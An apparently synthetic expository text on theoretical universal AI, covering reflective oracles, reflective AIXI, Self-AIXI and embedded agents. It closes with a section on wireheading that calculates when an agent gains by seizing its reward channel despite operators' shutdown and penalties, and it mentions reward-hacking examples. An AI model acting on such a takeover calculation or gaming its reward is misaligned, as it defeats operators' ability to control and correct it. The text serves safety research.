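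The full proof treats all queries together. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, a candidate solution consists of two infinite tables, one for the oracle's probability of answering yes to each query and one for the completed output probabilities of each machine. A rule maps each pair of tables to the set of pairs consistent with it after one more step of computation. These sets are never empty, have no gaps, and change without sudden breaks as the tables change. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some pair belongs to its own set, and that pair describes a reflective oracle.

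The theorem doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm that approaches one. At stage $k$, the algorithm holds provisional answers to the first $k$ queries, each a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps and checks that the answers satisfy the two conditions so far. If they do, it adds another query and refines the earlier answers. If no extension passes the check, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the algorithm backtracks to each stage only finitely often, and in the limit the answers form a reflective oracle.

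So at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, but the search is too slow to be practical. The first ten queries have about $10^{30}$ possible tables of answers, though the algorithm does not have to try them all.

### Building reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and Leike and colleagues later proved a central result that the earlier paper had stated without proof. The construction lists all probabilistic Turing machines that can query a fixed reflective oracle $O$. Each machine reads a history and an action and outputs a percept, and the oracle completes the machine's probabilities so that they add up to one. The resulting environments form reflective AIXI's hypothesis class, which contains every computable environment as well as environments that query the oracle.

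To belong to its own hypothesis class, the agent must be able to make predictions and choose actions using only a Turing machine and the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues describe a simple sampling procedure for predicting what follows a string $x$. The predictor picks a machine at random according to the prior and uses the oracle to find how probable $x$ was under that machine. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise starts again. Once it has kept a machine, it runs it and returns the next symbol. If two machines have equal prior weight and gave $x$ probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictor will keep the first four times as often as the second, as Bayesian updating requires. Since the procedure is itself a machine with access to the oracle, other machines in the class can use its predictions.

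Choosing is harder because, as with AIXI, a program may never be able to confirm that two levers are equally good. Leike and colleagues get around the problem by building a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{Left})-V(\text{Right})+1\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the expected reward of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and pulls Left if the answer is yes. If Left is worth 0.9 and Right 0.5, the probability is 0.7, so the oracle has to answer yes. If the levers are equally good, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle can give any answer, which does no harm because either lever is then optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs.

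Reflective AIXI's policy is therefore the same kind of machine as its hypotheses. Its hypotheses can describe a world that contains a second reflective AIXI, or a world that rewards the agent according to what its own policy would do.

The proof that AIXI is incomputable derives a contradiction from such a world, in which the environment runs AIXI's policy alongside the agent and rewards the agent only for deviating from it. Suppose this world lasts one cycle and the agent knows how it works. The environment samples an action from the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's actual action is different. The two actions are sampled independently, so they can differ even though they come from exactly the same policy. If the policy favoured Left, Right would have the higher expected reward, so the agent would always choose Right. The reverse holds if the policy favoured Right. The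 only consistent policy chooses each action half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5.

Like AIXI, reflective AIXI treats actions as a free input to every hypothesis. It can therefore represent a machine that follows its policy, but it has no hypothesis in which that machine produces the agent's next action. The completion step also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death, so reflective AIXI can represent death only as an explicit state.

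### The grain of truth problem

Including equally powerful agents in the hypothesis class matters most when several agents are learning about each other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally on its beliefs and those beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others are actually using. Kalai and Lehrer called this weight a grain of truth.

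The condition is difficult to satisfy. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed time, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include what the other will do. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy outside the set they consider, and then their beliefs no longer cover each other's behaviour.

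The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. AIXI's hypothesis class does not solve this problem because it does not contain AIXI. Leike and colleagues solved it with the reflective class, which they proved contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of Bayesian agents whose beliefs range over the class.

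This seems to conflict with a theorem by John Nachbar, which applies to many repeated games. Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can have all of the following properties:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives at least some fixed probability.
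- Each player always has a nearly optimal response in the class.

The reflective class lacks the third property. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle for the likely action of the $t$-th machine on the list and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list. If it is at position 500, the contrary strategy assigns probability zero to that strategy's action at step 500.

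### Matching pennies between two reflective agents

Suppose two reflective agents play a single round of matching pennies and both know the rules and each other's programs. Let $p$ be the probability that the first player chooses heads and $q$ the probability that the second does. The first player wants to match, so heads is worth $q$ and tails is worth $1-q$. The machine that compares them outputs 1 with probability

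$$\tfrac12\bigl(q-(1-q)+1\bigr)=q.$$

The first player therefore chooses heads if $q$ is above one half and tails if it is below. The second player wants a mismatch, and the same calculation gives $1-p$, so it chooses heads if $p$ is below one half.

If $p$ were above one half, the second player would always choose tails, so the first would too, making $p$ zero. If $p$ were below one half, the second player would always choose heads, so the first would too, making $p$ one. So $p$ is exactly one half, and similar reasoning shows that $q$ is too. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions about exact ties, not from an instruction in either program. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and two actions each, and the method extends to more actions.

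Agents that have to learn the game may do much worse. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective Bayesian agents that play matching pennies forever without knowing the rules or that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although the second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads.

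The second agent never tries this because its prior gives a very high probability to environments where any departure from its routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. The routine earns an average reward of one third, which is better than 0, so the agent keeps to it and never learns that departing from it carries no such penalty. The first agent has a similar prior and never tries playing heads every time. Neither agent explores, even though each has a grain of truth, meaning that its hypothesis class contains the true environment.

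Leike and colleagues solve this problem with Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Eventually, the second player will pick an environment without the threat and try something new. If all the agents use Thompson sampling over the reflective class, then for any small margin ε, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best response approaches 1. This holds for every computable game, even if the players start out unaware of each other. The agents do not necessarily learn how to respond in situations that never arise.

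The result requires the prior weights to sum to exactly one. The usual weighting by program length sums to less than one, and Wyeth and colleagues point out that an agent could then fail to pick any environment.

### Convergence without forced exploration

The 2016 paper also stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to reflective agents that know the game, but it did not construct the class of strategies needed to prove this. Wyeth and colleagues construct this class and a single strategy $\zeta$ within it that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other strategy in the class gives it. A player who models each opponent as $\zeta$ can learn to predict any strategy in the class.

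With these beliefs, players of a known, computable, infinitely repeated game almost surely eventually behave much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player must know its own payoffs, see the others' actions and act optimally on its beliefs, but it doesn't need to explore artificially or know that its opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

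A player that knows the rules cannot hold the beliefs that trapped the two agents in the earlier example. Whatever it expects its opponent to do next, some action gives it at least an even chance of winning. It can never believe that departing from a routine will make it lose every future round, so it has no reason to settle for winning a third of them.

The players' randomising depends on exact ties in expected reward. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that after small random real-number changes to the payoffs, rational players will almost certainly have no exact ties and will fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the reflective setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-number changes, because its class is countable. The oracle can also influence the players' expected rewards through how it completes machines that never halt, which is enough to make two values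 exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the players' behaviour depend heavily on the oracle.

### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, found another advantage of a predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. It concerns bit sequences in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this pattern if an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits.

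The reflective predictor always learns the rule for the even bits. Kusum's proof uses a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. This hypothesis belongs to the reflective class because the predictor does. The predictor's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by only a limited amount, and here all of the difference comes from the even bits. Its forecasts for those bits must therefore approach certainty. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such guarantee, because no hypothesis in its class can compute its forecasts.

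Kusum also proved a version for rules that only limit the probability of the next bit to a range. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470 over the whole infinite sequence. These theorems are only about prediction, but an agent's history can have the same form, with percepts that follow a rule and actions that don't.

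### Which oracle the agents share

Some games have several equilibria, and the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. Each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. This game has three equilibria: both always keep left, both always keep right, or each picks a side at random and they collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. If one robot's oracle settled on left and the other's settled on right, they would collide because each would have predicted the other's behaviour incorrectly.

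The theorems avoid this by giving all the players the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this assumption is critical and hard to justify. They find it more reasonable when an agent predicts itself, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

The choice of oracle also affects which environments the class contains. The class includes every computable environment under any oracle, but for any probability measure, some reflective oracle makes that measure computable. Reflective AIXI therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of oracle as well as on the reference machine, which AIXI already depends on.

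### Unlimited computation

When Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor presented reflective AIXI, they acknowledged that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real systems that predict each other will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, including what a given program will output. A reflective agent never has this kind of uncertainty, because it can find any machine's completed output probabilities to whatever precision it needs.

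The limit-computable oracle narrows this gap only in principle. It shows that the ideal is no harder to approximate than a nearly optimal AIXI, but it doesn't show that a machine with realistic computing power would behave like the ideal. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, warns that a theory of embedded agents with unlimited computation could be a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too. Researchers could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power or its environment's grows faster. Wyeth had also tried to design an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a limited reasoning engine, and concluded that AIXI's computing power left the engine little of interest to do.

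The repair also does not help with self-improvement. Reflective AIXI has an exact model of its policy, but like AIXI it assumes that all its future decisions will be perfect, so it has no reason to improve that policy.

### A policy is not a machine

Reflective oracles answer the objection that no hypothesis can contain AIXI's complete rule for choosing actions. But such a rule leaves out most facts about the hardware that runs it, including the heat and register contents that determine the reward in Soares's games. A hypothesis in the reflective class can query the oracle for what a copy of the agent would do, but the oracle returns the answer without running the copy, so the answer includes nothing about time, memory or heat. A hypothesis could also include a physical model of the copy's hardware, but it would still treat the agent's own action as a free input.

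The original work on reflective oracles, by Fallenstein and colleagues, places the agent's program inside a world program. But it assumes that, when making a choice, the agent already has a second program that gives the outcome of each possible action, for example $20 for one and $15 for the other. For a robot, this program might simulate the world with the robot's output signal replaced by each option. The critic in the LessWrong debate called this injection code, and the oracle does not help the agent find where to put it. Meulemans and colleagues likewise describe the 2016 result as a solution for dualistic agents.

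Wyeth discusses a case, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which this gap would cause harm. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Reflective AIXI would do the same, because it also plans its future actions instead of predicting them. To learn to stay out, the robot needs to treat its own next action as something it might get wrong.

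## Treating the agent's actions as something to predict

The robot in the nuclear disaster site keeps returning to the contaminated rooms because AIXI's formula selects every future action without forecasting any of them. Several researchers have changed this by extending the agent's beliefs to cover its own actions. The agent can then treat an action it is considering as evidence about the world, or it can forecast what it will do later and judge its plans by that forecast. These two uses fix different faults, and most of the designs below include only one of them.

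### One prior for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter defined in 2025, is the most direct change. It applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so each hypothesis is a program that prints both and takes no input. A program that simulates a universe from its first moment is now a valid hypothesis without injection code.

To evaluate an action $a$ after a history $h$, the agent adds $a$ to the history and asks which percept $e$ will follow:

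$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}.$$

Here $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis, $w_i$ is its prior weight and $\xi_U$ is the mixture of all the hypotheses. AIXI updates the weights only when it receives a percept. Joint AIXI also updates them after each action, in favour of the hypotheses that assigned that action a higher probability.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, both levers give a reward of 1 and the agent pulls Left with probability 0.9. Under the second, both levers give a reward of 0 and the agent pulls Left with probability 0.1. Pulling Left raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so the expected reward is 0.9 for Left and 0.1 for Right. Joint AIXI therefore pulls Left, although the choice of lever doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

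Evidential decision theory works this way, recommending the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory rates the two levers equally, because neither causes a higher reward than the other. Wyeth and Hutter add that joint AIXI is a rather short-sighted evidential reasoner, because it does not treat the actions it intends to take later as evidence.

The change affects the dispute over injection code. A physics-only hypothesis has no influence on AIXI's choice, but in joint AIXI it predicts an action and a reward together, so it raises or lowers the value of the action it predicts. If the best physical theory predicts with near certainty that the agent will pull Left, though, the value of Right comes almost entirely from worse theories. The mixture gives every action some probability, which avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but the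 agent's beliefs about unlikely actions may still not be sensible.

### An environment that echoes the action

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on about the simplest environment possible, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number back as its reward:

$$\mu(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=1\ \text{ if } e_t=a_t,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

AIXI has no trouble here. If the echo environment has a weight of 1/64, AIXI's mixture never gives the true percepts a probability below 1/64, whatever the actions, so its total prediction loss is at most 6 bits. Joint AIXI has no such limit. Let $\xi^U$ be its beliefs about percepts given actions. By adapting the theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on predicting selected bits, Wyeth and Hutter proved that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which

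$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\to 0.$$

The expression is the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts having copied the first $t$ actions, as they in fact did. Along this sequence, the probability that the predictor assigns to the next echo keeps dropping below some fixed level less than 1, however many echoes came before.

A second theorem helps to explain the failure. Normalising the universal prior, which is a semimeasure, means dividing by the total probability of the possible next symbols:

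$$\hat\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi_U(e\mid ha)}{\sum_{e'}\xi_U(e'\mid ha)}.$$

If the predictor gives the correct percept probability 0.45 and the wrong one 0.05, leaving 0.5 missing, normalising raises the correct one to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class, for any sequence of actions, provided that the percepts never stop. So in the echo environment, the original predictor does learn that the wrong percept is very unlikely compared with the right one. The missing probability belongs to programs that print nothing more. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, the original predictor keeps assigning this probability to the agent's imminent death, and normalising stops this by removing the agent's way of representing death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their result extends to environments with random percepts, but that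 question is open.

The failure requires an adversarially chosen sequence of actions, which is incomputable and which joint AIXI might never produce. In the echo environment, an agent that understood its situation would output 1 every time, and the joint predictor would learn the resulting history of ones because it is so simple. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would come to act this way. Its policy, like AIXI's, is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees do not apply to a history that includes its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter assumed the worst case because they could find no useful guarantee about the actions.

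Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that uses the same universe programs but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts given the actions. Up to a constant factor, its probabilities are at least as high as those of AIXI's and joint AIXI's mixtures, so it can learn the echo environment whatever actions the agent takes. They call it arguably more natural than joint AIXI but do not develop it into an agent.

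### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took the other route and had the agent forecast its later behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate mixtures: $\xi$ over environments, as in AIXI, and $\zeta$ over policies it might be following. It picks the action

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step. Self-AIXI has one, at the present step.

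The agent can still improve. By its own estimate, the action it chooses is at least as good as the average action $\zeta$ predicted. That action enters the history, $\zeta$ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, and the agent's next choice improves on that. Game-playing programs such as MuZero similarly train a policy to predict the results of their own search. In Catt and colleagues' experiments with computable approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three of five environments and equalled it in the other two.

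An agent of this kind could learn to avoid the contaminated rooms. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step outside. Inside, it earns 1 when it works properly and 0 when radiation scrambles its commands, and it has worked properly in only a fifth of its past steps there. AIXI plans to work properly and so expects 1 per step. Self-AIXI forecasts its behaviour from this record, expects about 0.2, and stays outside.

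Catt and colleagues' main theorem covers an agent whose commands reach the environment unchanged. They proved that, under two conditions, Self-AIXI's expected reward, calculated under the mixture $\xi$, approaches AIXI's in every environment in the class.

The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class that $\zeta$ covers. Catt and colleagues suggested adding it to the class with some positive weight but left the details for later. This is difficult because the policy depends on $\zeta$, so adding the policy changes $\zeta$ and with it the policy. Wyeth and colleagues solved this problem with reflective oracles, which allow a single class to contain both a suitable $\zeta$ and the policy that Self-AIXI derives from it. They also found a mistake in the published formula for $Q$, which does not update the beliefs about policies on the action being considered. With that update,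 for example, a robot that has just made a clever first move would be more confident of making a clever second one, as it should be.

The second condition is called "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta(h)$ be the gap between the best achievable value and the value of behaving as the self-model predicts, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The condition compares the expected gap one step later after two actions: the one that leaves the largest gap, and one drawn from the self-model. The first gap may be at most $1+\alpha$ times the second, where $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the worst action must leave a gap less than about 11 percent larger than the self-model's action would. Then, once the expected gain from optimising a single action falls below $\beta$, the total gap is less than

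$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$, that is about 0.018.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for universal priors in 2025. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a reference machine for which the agent never comes to act optimally given its own beliefs, even though its hypotheses include the truth. The proof adapts Leike and Hutter's priors that lock AIXI into a bad policy, so it depends on a specially chosen reference machine.

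An agent's forecasts of its own actions can trap it. Suppose a robot can stay put for a reward of 0.2, or open a door and then press a button for a reward of 1. Its self-model predicts only a 10 percent chance that it will press the button once the door is open, so it values opening the door at 0.1 and stays put. If it ever opened the door, it would press the button, because pressing would then be the best next action. But it never opens the door, so its self-model never improves. Planning two steps ahead would solve this case, but not one that requires a longer chain of moves. Meulemans and colleagues proved that the agents converge if they plan further and further ahead as time passes.

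### The agent as bits in the environment

Orseau and Ring had gone much further in 2012. In space-time embedded intelligence, the environment computes the agent. They picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent, and the machine reads and writes that tape like any other. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's tape at time $t$. The value of a history of such contents is

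$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces those contents next, $u$ is a utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on that time step. The formula contains no actions and no maximum, because everything after the first step follows from the environment's own workings. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, and the programmers make it. They pick the program with the highest value among those up to a certain length, which stands for the number of bits they are prepared to write.

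Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and the agent may have to learn to dodge gliders. The agent need not contain the utility function. After a few steps the agent may have moved or merged with its surroundings, and then $\pi_t$ is only a window onto part of the grid.

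This framework covers the games that AIXItl loses. If a thermometer destroys the prizes when the machine runs hot, $\rho$ includes the thermometer, and programs that compute less score higher. If Omega inspects eight registers, programs that will hold the right code in them score higher. But when environments can depend on an agent's code, no agent can do well in all of them, because for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

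The framework avoids paradoxes of self-reference because the designer compares programs from outside, and the winning program reasons about itself only as far as that helps. Anyone who tries to write that program still has to deal with the paradoxes. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares found in a version based on formal logic. An agent reasons that it need not do an important task now because its future self will do it. Its future self reasons the same way, and the task never gets done.

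Wyeth and Hutter accept that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they object that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects more specifically that the framework doesn't specify what the agent observes, so it offers no way to calculate $\rho$, which Orseau and Ring describe as the universe we live in. They admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". AIXI's universal prior, by contrast, comes with a rule for learning from percepts. The objection is fair, because the formula defines what a designer should want from a program but gives almost no help in finding one.

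### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues return to joint AIXI's single prior and define it over a class of hypotheses that can contain the agent. Their embedded AIXI uses its actions as well as its percepts to update its beliefs about which universe it is in, so it too is an evidential reasoner.

They first proved when this matters. If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, an embedded agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one. Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures amount to such a prior. They measure the departure from independence in a universe made up of policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ by

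$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

They then proved that a universal prior is never independent, for any reference machine. Intuitively, shared parts shorten a universe's description. The description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent is nearly 1,000 bits shorter than that of a universe with two unrelated agents of that size, so the prior gives it close to $2^{1{,}000}$ times the weight. An agent with such a prior takes seriously the possibility that others think as it does.

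The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Two identical embedded agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to its opponent being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the opponent's policy is drawn independently from the same prior. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the agent thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy.

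At first the agents defect. Each round in which they match is evidence for the copy hypothesis. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect $k$ times in a row against a defector. The agents switch to cooperation after the first $k$ rounds for which

$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ falls through 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If $m_k$ never falls below one ninth, they defect forever. A causal reasoner would defect in every round, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues agree that the agent's move only gives information about the opponent's move and does not affect it. Proponents of the two decision theories have long disagreed about whether an agent should act on such information, and the theorems of Meulemans and colleagues do not resolve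 that dispute.

In repeated games, if the agents' hypotheses include the truth, their play converges to what Meulemans and colleagues call an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and its predictions increasingly match what it observes. Permanent defection can also be such an equilibrium, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

Reflective oracles supply one class of universes that contains these agents. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses can query its own forecasts. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor leaves out the probability that a program runs forever, and this missing probability can represent the end of the universe, including the agent. This restores the representation of death that reflective AIXI loses. However, all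 agents that use the inductor must share one prior. Each agent can also make only a limited number of queries per action, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, with small errors.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What it predicts | What it assumes | Which failure it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | No guarantee that its policy fits its hypotheses | Physics-only hypotheses have no influence on the choice |
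| Self-AIXI | Actions and percepts separately | Its policy is in its class; its self-model is "sensible off-policy" | The agent takes its future decisions to be perfect |
| Space-time embedding | The agent's entire state | Someone supplies $\rho$ | The world cannot read, alter or run the agent |
| Embedded AIXI | Actions and percepts together | A reflective oracle or reflective universal inductor | No hypothesis contains the agent; physics-only hypotheses have no influence |

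Joint AIXI and the version of embedded AIXI with unlimited planning use predicted actions only as evidence. When they plan, they still take the best action at every future step, so they would walk back into the contaminated rooms. Embedded agents that plan a fixed number of steps rely on their self-model for later steps, where they can foresee their own failures. The two repairs conflict because planning further ahead frees an agent from the door-and-button trap but also replaces more of the self-model's forecast with the assumption of perfect decisions. There is no theorem on how far ahead an agent should plan if its future decisions are unreliable.

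Heat remains a problem for every design except space-time embedding. Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and embedded AIXI can learn that a hot machine loses the prizes. But each completes its whole calculation before it acts, and none has an action that shortens the calculation.

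## Why AIXI would seize its reward channel

Joint AIXI, Self-AIXI and embedded AIXI differ from Hutter's agent in what they believe about their own actions, but they still choose actions by the reward they expect to receive. Better beliefs about themselves don't protect them from wireheading, the second problem on Tyler's list. The term alludes to experiments in the 1950s in which researchers wired a lever to the reward centres of rats' brains. As Muehlhauser and Hibbard recount in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, even when this meant not eating.

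### Wireheading, bad specifications and deceived senses

A cleaning robot might get its reward from a program that checks its camera image for dirt. The robot could sweep the dirt under the carpet. The program would then work as written, but the task would be badly specified because the designers chose the wrong test. The robot could also deceive its own senses by hanging a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. Or it could disconnect the program and feed the highest possible number into its reward input. Only the last of these is wireheading in the strict sense, because the robot controls the reward channel itself.

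*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives similar examples. In one, an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016 learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race, because the task was badly specified. In another, the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, and the robot learns that it gets the maximum reward whenever it stands there. The robot can exploit this sensory error without having planned to hijack anything.

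The distinction matters for repairs, because a better test for dirt would stop the robot from using the carpet but would do nothing about the disconnected program. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) therefore lists wireheading, delusion boxes (devices for deceiving one's own senses) and misspecified reward functions as separate reasons for calling reinforcement learning unsafe. The 2017 paper groups the cases together as "reward corruption", because in each of them the agent observes a different reward from the one its designers intended.

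### The argument in five premises

The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, with an early version of the argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. It has five premises:

1. AIXI values only the reward numbers it receives.
2. Those numbers have a physical source in the environment, such as a button, a wire or another computer.
3. Some sequence of actions open to the agent would give it control of that source.
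4. AIXI will learn this.
5. AIXI expects more reward from controlling the source than from doing the task.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of any machine that people could build, although in Hutter's formalism the reward appears on a tape. The third depends on the machine and its surroundings. A program that can only output legal chess moves may have no way to reach the hardware that scores its games, while a robot with arms and a screwdriver probably has one.

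The fourth premise needs more defence than it usually gets. Suppose the cleaning robot considers two programs. In one, the reward depends on whether the floor is clean. In the other, it depends on the voltage on a wire, and a clean floor normally produces the right voltage. The two make the same predictions as long as the equipment works. Their predictions would differ if a connector came loose, or if the inspection program crashed and the reward stayed at its last value. AIXI could learn from such accidents that the reward depends on the wire, without ever having experienced a takeover. But the accidents might never happen, and a badly chosen reference machine could keep AIXI from ever testing the wire, just as one could keep it from trying the better lever.

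Lacking a self-model doesn't stop AIXI from seizing its reward channel. The reward is part of what AIXI receives from the environment, so AIXI can model a takeover like any other effect of its actions on its percepts. Its hypothesis class includes programs in which a certain movement of the arm makes every later reward equal to 1, just as it includes programs in which a lever gives a reward of 4. AIXI doesn't have to know that the computer at the other end of the wire is its own. If anything, this ignorance makes the takeover more dangerous, because an agent with the anvil problem might smash its own processor while digging for the wire.

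The missing self-model does keep AIXI from trying to rewrite the part of its program that adds up rewards, because AIXI's hypotheses don't contain that part. It would have no reason to do so anyway, because it compares plans by its present formula, under which changing how rewards are added up has no value unless the rewards themselves go up.

### When a takeover is worth trying

The fifth premise can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left and its task gives a reward of 0.7 per step, for a total of 700. A takeover takes 10 steps without reward and, if it works, gives a reward of 1 at each of the other 990 steps.

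If a failed takeover would end all reward, perhaps because the operators would switch the agent off, then an attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $990p$. The agent should commit to the takeover only if this exceeds 700, which requires $p$ to be above about 71 percent.

If the agent can go back to work after a failed attempt, it risks much less. Failure then leaves it with 990 steps at 0.7, or 693, so it has lost only 7. Success gains it 290. The attempt is worthwhile if

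$$990p+693(1-p)>700,$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 2.4 percent.

With $m$ steps left in the agent's life, committing requires a chance above $0.7m/(m-10)$, and trying requires one above $7/(0.3(m-10))$. As $m$ grows, the first threshold falls toward 0.7 and the second toward 0.

| Steps left | Chance needed if failure ends all reward | Chance needed if the agent can return to the task |
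|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 0.23% |

With fewer than 34 steps left, even a takeover that is certain to succeed isn't worth the lost reward. If the agent has a very long life ahead, almost any chance of success justifies an attempt that it can abandon. An irreversible attempt is never worthwhile at such low odds, because however long the agent lives, it gives up 0.7 a step for a chance at 1.

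Two obvious precautions also weaken as the number of steps grows. The operators could raise the reward for the task to 0.99 per step. Over 1,000 steps, this removes the incentive to seize the channel, since the task and a certain takeover would both yield 990. Over 10,000 steps, however, an attempt that the agent can abandon becomes worthwhile at about a 10 percent chance of success. Alternatively, the operators could leave the reward at 0.7 and deduct 50 points for each failed attempt. Over 1,000 steps, this raises the chance of success needed to justify an attempt from 2.4 to about 16 percent. Over 10,000 steps, the agent needs only about a 1.9 percent chance, even with the deduction.

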